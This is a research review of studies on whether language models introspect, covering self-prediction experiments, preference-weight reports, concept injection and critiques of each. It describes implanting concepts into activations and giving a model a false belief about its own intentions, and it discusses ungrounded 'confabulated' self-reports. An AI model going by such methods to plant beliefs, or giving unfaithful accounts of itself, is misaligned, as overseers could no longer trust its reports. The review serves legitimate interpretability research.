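
Lindsey illustrates the last condition with a hypothetical model whose neurons are stimulated to push it towards the word "love" while someone asks what it is thinking about. The model might begin "I am thinking about" in response to the question, and then say "love" because of the stimulation. The sentence would describe the model's state correctly, and the state would have caused it, but the model would not have recognised anything about itself before saying the word.

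Lindsey's criteria for introspection do not include privileged access, although the internality criterion rules out self-reports that the model infers from its own earlier outputs, which an outsider could read just as well. Lindsey concedes that his experiments give only indirect evidence of metacognitive representation.

### Predicting its own answers

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) describes early research on self-knowledge by Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in which a model estimated the probability that it would answer a factual question correctly before answering it. Good estimates alone don't show privileged access, because some questions are hard for everyone. An outsider who knew nothing about the model could predict that it was more likely to know the capital of France than the capital of a medieval duchy. Kadavath and colleagues therefore also compared models'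 estimates of their own knowledge with estimates from models trained to predict another model's knowledge. Binder and colleagues call the results mixed but generally positive, for models about as capable as GPT-3.

Binder and colleagues asked models to predict properties of their own outputs. For example, a model might complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji". If asked in a separate session for the second character of its response to that prompt, it would have to answer "u" without writing out the completion or any reasoning. They asked for a property of the response because a model could reproduce the response itself by ignoring the question and continuing the prompt.

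Models were poor at predicting their own behaviour without specific training, so Binder and colleagues trained a model on 30,000 questions about its own behaviour. They trained a second model on the same number of questions about the first model's behaviour, and tested both on new kinds of task.

| Model predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
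| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain both results. More training data didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

Another experiment comes closer to testing grounding. Binder and colleagues changed the behaviour of a GPT-4o model that could already predict its own behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no questions about the model itself. On prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%.

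The ability was narrow. Models did no better than guessing the most common answer when they had to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of a story's main character. GPT-3.5 predicted itself only 0.8 percentage points better than another model did. The other model did just as well on a more practical question, whether a model would be swayed by a hint or by a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" On that question, Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time.

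### The objection from consistency

The team also presented the experiments in a forum post, *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, where a reader proposed a simpler explanation. Training may have taught the model to skip the words "if you were asked" and read the question as "What is the second letter of the next word?" The first model would then do well because it completes the sentence the same way both times, while the second would do badly because it completes the sentence differently from the first.

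The authors replied that the task involves more than rewording, because the model has to work out its response internally and then extract a letter from it, which models did poorly before training. In one reply, they accepted that the match "could just be a form of consistency", but argued that a model could still learn about itself this way. A person who imagines standing at the lever in the trolley problem may discover that she would pull it, and so learn something about her values. A model that works out what it would say about raising prices might likewise learn that it tends to choose the option that makes more money.

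This is a reasonable defence of calling the result self-knowledge. But the model learns only how it would behave, which a tester could also learn by running it on the prompt, as Binder and colleagues acknowledge. The model can know that it would choose to raise prices without knowing why.

The comparison with an outsider may also have put the second model at a disadvantage, because it was asked what "you" would output when the right answer concerned another model. The authors said on the forum that they had assumed the effect would disappear over thousands of examples but had not tested this.

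Another reader suggested an analogy with statistics. Two linear regressions fitted to different halves of a dataset may resemble each other more than either resembles a logistic regression, but nobody would conclude that linear regression is introspective. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025) raises the same problem. A model may predict itself better than it predicts another model simply because the two differ in their training data or biases. The paper tested models' judgements about language and, according to *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026), found that similarity between models largely explained the advantage a model had in reporting on itself.

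People's judgements about language can match how they speak even without introspection. A Glaswegian who thinks "the car needs washed" sounds fine probably uses that construction herself. Her opinion predicts her speech better than a Londoner's does, but her neighbour's may predict it equally well. A linguist could credit her with privileged access only if her opinion predicted her speech better than her neighbour's did.

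### Self-prediction without special training

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, compared models that had not been trained to predict themselves. The tasks included naming a particular word in a response before writing the response, and identifying which of five wordings of a question had produced a given response. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021).

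This comparison is weaker evidence of privileged access than Binder and colleagues' result, because the outside models had no training on the behaviour they had to predict. A model that answered every question as if it were about itself would be right about itself and often wrong about the others.

One task is harder to explain this way. Naphade and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 ethical dilemmas and asked it to predict, without reasoning, what it would choose after reasoning. Its predictions were closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate answers were, so it was doing more than repeating those answers.

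The model may still have had no knowledge of its later choices. When Naphade and colleagues examined attention in another model, Qwen3-32B, they found that the request for a prediction spread attention over more of the text. They conjecture that this leads to a more careful analysis of the dilemma. If so, the request may have brought the first model's answer closer to the one it gives after reasoning, without any self-knowledge.

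### Preferences that common knowledge can't supply

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) asked models about the weights behind their choices, and made sure the models could not answer from common knowledge. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat, who each chose between options that differed in five attributes. They drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each decision-maker's attributes, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, 5,000 in all, without stating the weights.

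The rest of the experiment resembles policy capturing with a model as the judge. Plunkett and colleagues had each model make new choices for the characters and estimated its revealed weights by regression. They asked for its stated weights in separate sessions, so the model couldn't infer those weights by looking back at its choices.

The stated and revealed weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. When the original models, without the new preferences, answered the same questions, their stated weights correlated with the trained models' revealed weights at only 0.10 and −0.01. Common knowledge therefore explains very little of the agreement.

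Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to report the weights of half the characters correctly and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. They also rose for new characters whose preferences the models had to imagine, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. This last result is weaker evidence of introspection because these preferences were not randomised, so common knowledge can help again. The training may have taught the models to choose better numbers for ordinary assumptions.

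Even the main result doesn't establish privileged access. The training examples implicitly contain the preferences, so an outsider with the same 5,000 choices could estimate the weights by regression. The random weights correlated with the models' revealed weights at 0.84 and 0.87, so anyone who recovered the random weights accurately would have described the models' choices much better than the models did. Under Binder and colleagues' definition, a fact isn't introspective if a stronger model could work it out from the same training data.

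Plunkett and colleagues say they did not test whether the models introspect. Training a model to prefer low ceilings might, as a side effect, have given it a disposition to *say* that it prefers them. Similarly, a shop's website and till can show the same prices because both look them up in one database, or because someone typed the prices into each. If the shop changes the prices in the till, the website's prices will change too only if they share the database.

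### Whether the report and the choice share a cause

To look for the shared database, Atkinson and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 characters and five attributes on the Qwen3 models, whose weights are public. They trained only an *adapter*, a small set of weights added to the unchanged original ones, so they could study the learned preferences by switching parts of it off. The training included choices but no reports.

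They saved the adapter of the largest model, with 32 billion weights, at two points in its training:

| Correlation | Step 1,000 | Step 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Revealed weights with the weights it was trained on | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Stated weights with revealed weights | about 0.25 | 0.83 |

The model could choose as intended well before it could describe how it chose. Atkinson and colleagues call the second correlation "faithfulness", although it measures only whether the report matches behaviour. They use "introspection" only for reports that are also grounded.

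Before this training, every Qwen3 model that Atkinson and colleagues tried except the smallest described its choices better than chance. They suspect that common sense guided both the choices and the reports, as in the example of the flats. Random preferences broke this link between choices and reports, and only the largest model began to recover it. In the models with 4 and 8 billion weights, the reports ended up negatively correlated with the choices, which Atkinson and colleagues can't fully explain.

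The model processes text in a sequence of 64 layers. To find out what had changed between step 1,000 and step 3,000, Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapter from one layer after another. The preferences were located five or six layers earlier at step 3,000 than at step 1,000. They speculate that a model can report a preference only if the preference is available early enough to be used by the machinery the model already has for putting things into words.

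They tested this on a smaller version of the model, with 14 billion weights and 40 layers. It could not report its preferences accurately when they trained every layer, but its reports became markedly better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. Training only later layers did not help, so the improvement wasn't simply due to having fewer trainable weights.

### Comparing 32 pairs of models

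Atkinson and colleagues used 32 pairs of models in their main experiment. The two models in a pair learned one new character's preferences from the same examples, but one started from the adapter at step 1,000 and the other from step 3,000. They kept only pairs in which both models chose well, with a correlation of at least 0.9 with the intended weights. The reports also had to match the choices closely in one model (above 0.9) and poorly in the other (below 0.3).

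They then gradually switched on the newly trained weights and estimated how much each part contributed to the model's decisions and to its reports. They compared the two lists of scores for each model by cosine similarity, which CC-SHAP also uses. The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.36 for the difference. Reports depended most on layer 38 in both groups. Decisions also depended most on layer 38 in the accurate reporters, but on layer 49 in the inaccurate ones.

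These scores only estimate causes, so Atkinson and colleagues checked them by intervention. They found the parts that mattered most to one task, switched on only those, and ran the *other* task. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than the inaccurate ones to recover a given share of the new weights' effect.

A behavioural check comparing reports with choices would also have separated the two groups, but it could not have shown whether an accurate report drew on the same stored preferences as the choices or on a separate copy. The similarity score gives evidence on that question and can be calculated without reading the report, so it might be useful where a report can't be checked against behaviour. A model with accurate reports but a low score might be what Atkinson and colleagues call a "correct confabulator", whose reports are true but not grounded.

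The method can't yet identify such a model, because the scores of accurate and inaccurate reporters overlap. The standard deviations were 0.26 for accurate reporters and 0.10 for inaccurate ones. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, a cut-off at 0.2 would pick out about 70% of the accurate reporters and 12% of the inaccurate ones.

Training length is also a possible confound. All 64 models started from one of two adapters, the accurate reporters from the one at step 3,000 and the inaccurate reporters from the one at step 1,000. Longer training might have raised the similarity for reasons unrelated to the reports. Atkinson and colleagues partly address this by comparing 100 characters within the step-1,000 model. Characters whose preferences the model reported more accurately had higher similarity, but the correlation was only 0.197, with a confidence interval from 0.006 to 0.375.

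The setting is also narrow. The experimenters had given the models their preferences, which were weighted sums of five attributes and so simpler than most of the reasons people want from a chatbot. The paired comparison used a single family of models.

### Planting a concept in the model

Lindsey tests grounding by changing a model's internal state directly. In *concept injection*, he records a model's activations (the numbers that pass through it) while it reads text in capital letters, and subtracts its activations on a control text. He adds the difference to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation and asks whether it notices an injected thought. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting. It had not yet written anything from which it could have inferred the concept.

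Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best of the models Lindsey tested, detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time when he injected it at a suitable layer and strength. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) reports that the production models had no false positives in 100 trials without an injection. Since Lindsey knew what he had injected, these successes are good evidence that the detection and naming were grounded. They aren't evidence that the rest of a model's description is. For example, Opus 4.1 also called the thought "overly intense", which Lindsey says may be embellishment.

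In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's response as if the model had written it. When asked about the word, the model called it an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations before the word appeared, the model accepted the word as intended. It seems to have judged whether it meant the word partly by its earlier internal state. Asking the model whether it meant a word is closer to an ordinary question about one's reasons, but the result also shows that an experimenter can give the model a false belief about its intentions.

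### Whether detecting a change is introspection

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a test of introspection must require both privileged access and *second-order computation*, meaning that the model represents something about its own representations. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number exceeded a threshold. Its reports would be accurate and grounded, but it would not be monitoring its states as such.

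Some earlier experiments turned out not to require privileged access. In one, researchers gave a model prompts that contradicted what it knew, for example by suggesting that the capital of France is Rome. They sorted the prompts into three classes by how strongly the model's activations favoured its original belief, and asked the model to predict the class. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time. A simple classifier that was given only the two competing answers, such as "Paris" and "Rome", and not the model's activations, was right 49% of the time.

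Detecting an injected concept requires privileged access, since the injection doesn't change the text. But in Lindsey's trials, a model that only detected something unusual would give the same answers as one that recognised an intervention. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept, without any change to its activations. Four models with public weights often misidentified these as injections, even when explicitly instructed to tell the two apart. Singh and colleagues could not run the test on the Claude models that Lindsey used, which might do better.

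Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, reply that detecting something unusual can be introspection. It meets Lindsey's criteria if the report is grounded, internal and more than a direct translation of the change into words. They injected a concept at one of ten positions in a text, or nowhere, and asked the model to name the position or answer "none". Three models with 4 to 12 billion weights named the right position 44% to 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing randomly among the positions.

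Zou and colleagues also found that some parts of the models affect whether they report a change, while others help select which position they report. Restoring the first set to their normal values suppressed reports even when the second set still carried the position. This makes it less likely that the models directly translate the injected concept into words, but it doesn't show that they represent the change as a change in themselves, which Singh and colleagues ask for.

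The success rates are also somewhat inflated, because Zou and colleagues tested each model on the concepts it had located best in earlier trials. Ferrara got a very different result when he asked eight models of 0.5 to 15 billion weights whether their computation had been altered. Their answers distinguished real alterations from sham ones with an AUROC of about 0.5007, where guessing gives 0.50.

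A model can contain information about its own state without using it in a report. In two of Ferrara's models, a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on the activations, detected the alteration with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy. A model he trained to report such alterations did so almost perfectly. Another model always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but its stated confidence was lower after a real alteration.

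Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, traced how a model comes to use information in its own activations. They studied OLMo 3 32B, whose developers published versions from throughout its training. They altered the model's activations for one of nine sentences and asked it which one. After 8.4 billion tokens of training, a linear probe could identify the sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model was at chance (11.1%). By the end of this training, the probe reached 99.1% and the model 89.6%, although nobody had trained the model to report on itself.

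But the model reached 89.6% accuracy on a very conspicuous change, a pattern four times the size of a typical activation, injected at the first layer. When Rubin and colleagues injected a pattern of the same relative strength six layers later, accuracy dropped to 37.7%. The probe could identify the altered sentence 37.2% of the time even in an untrained network, so reading the trace of an injection takes little sophistication.

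Rubin and colleagues conclude that a model that can find the altered sentence does not necessarily have broader access to its own computation. Naming the sentence requires the model to read one strong signal that an experimenter put there, but explaining why it turned down a candidate would require it to know which of the many facts in the résumé led it to that decision.
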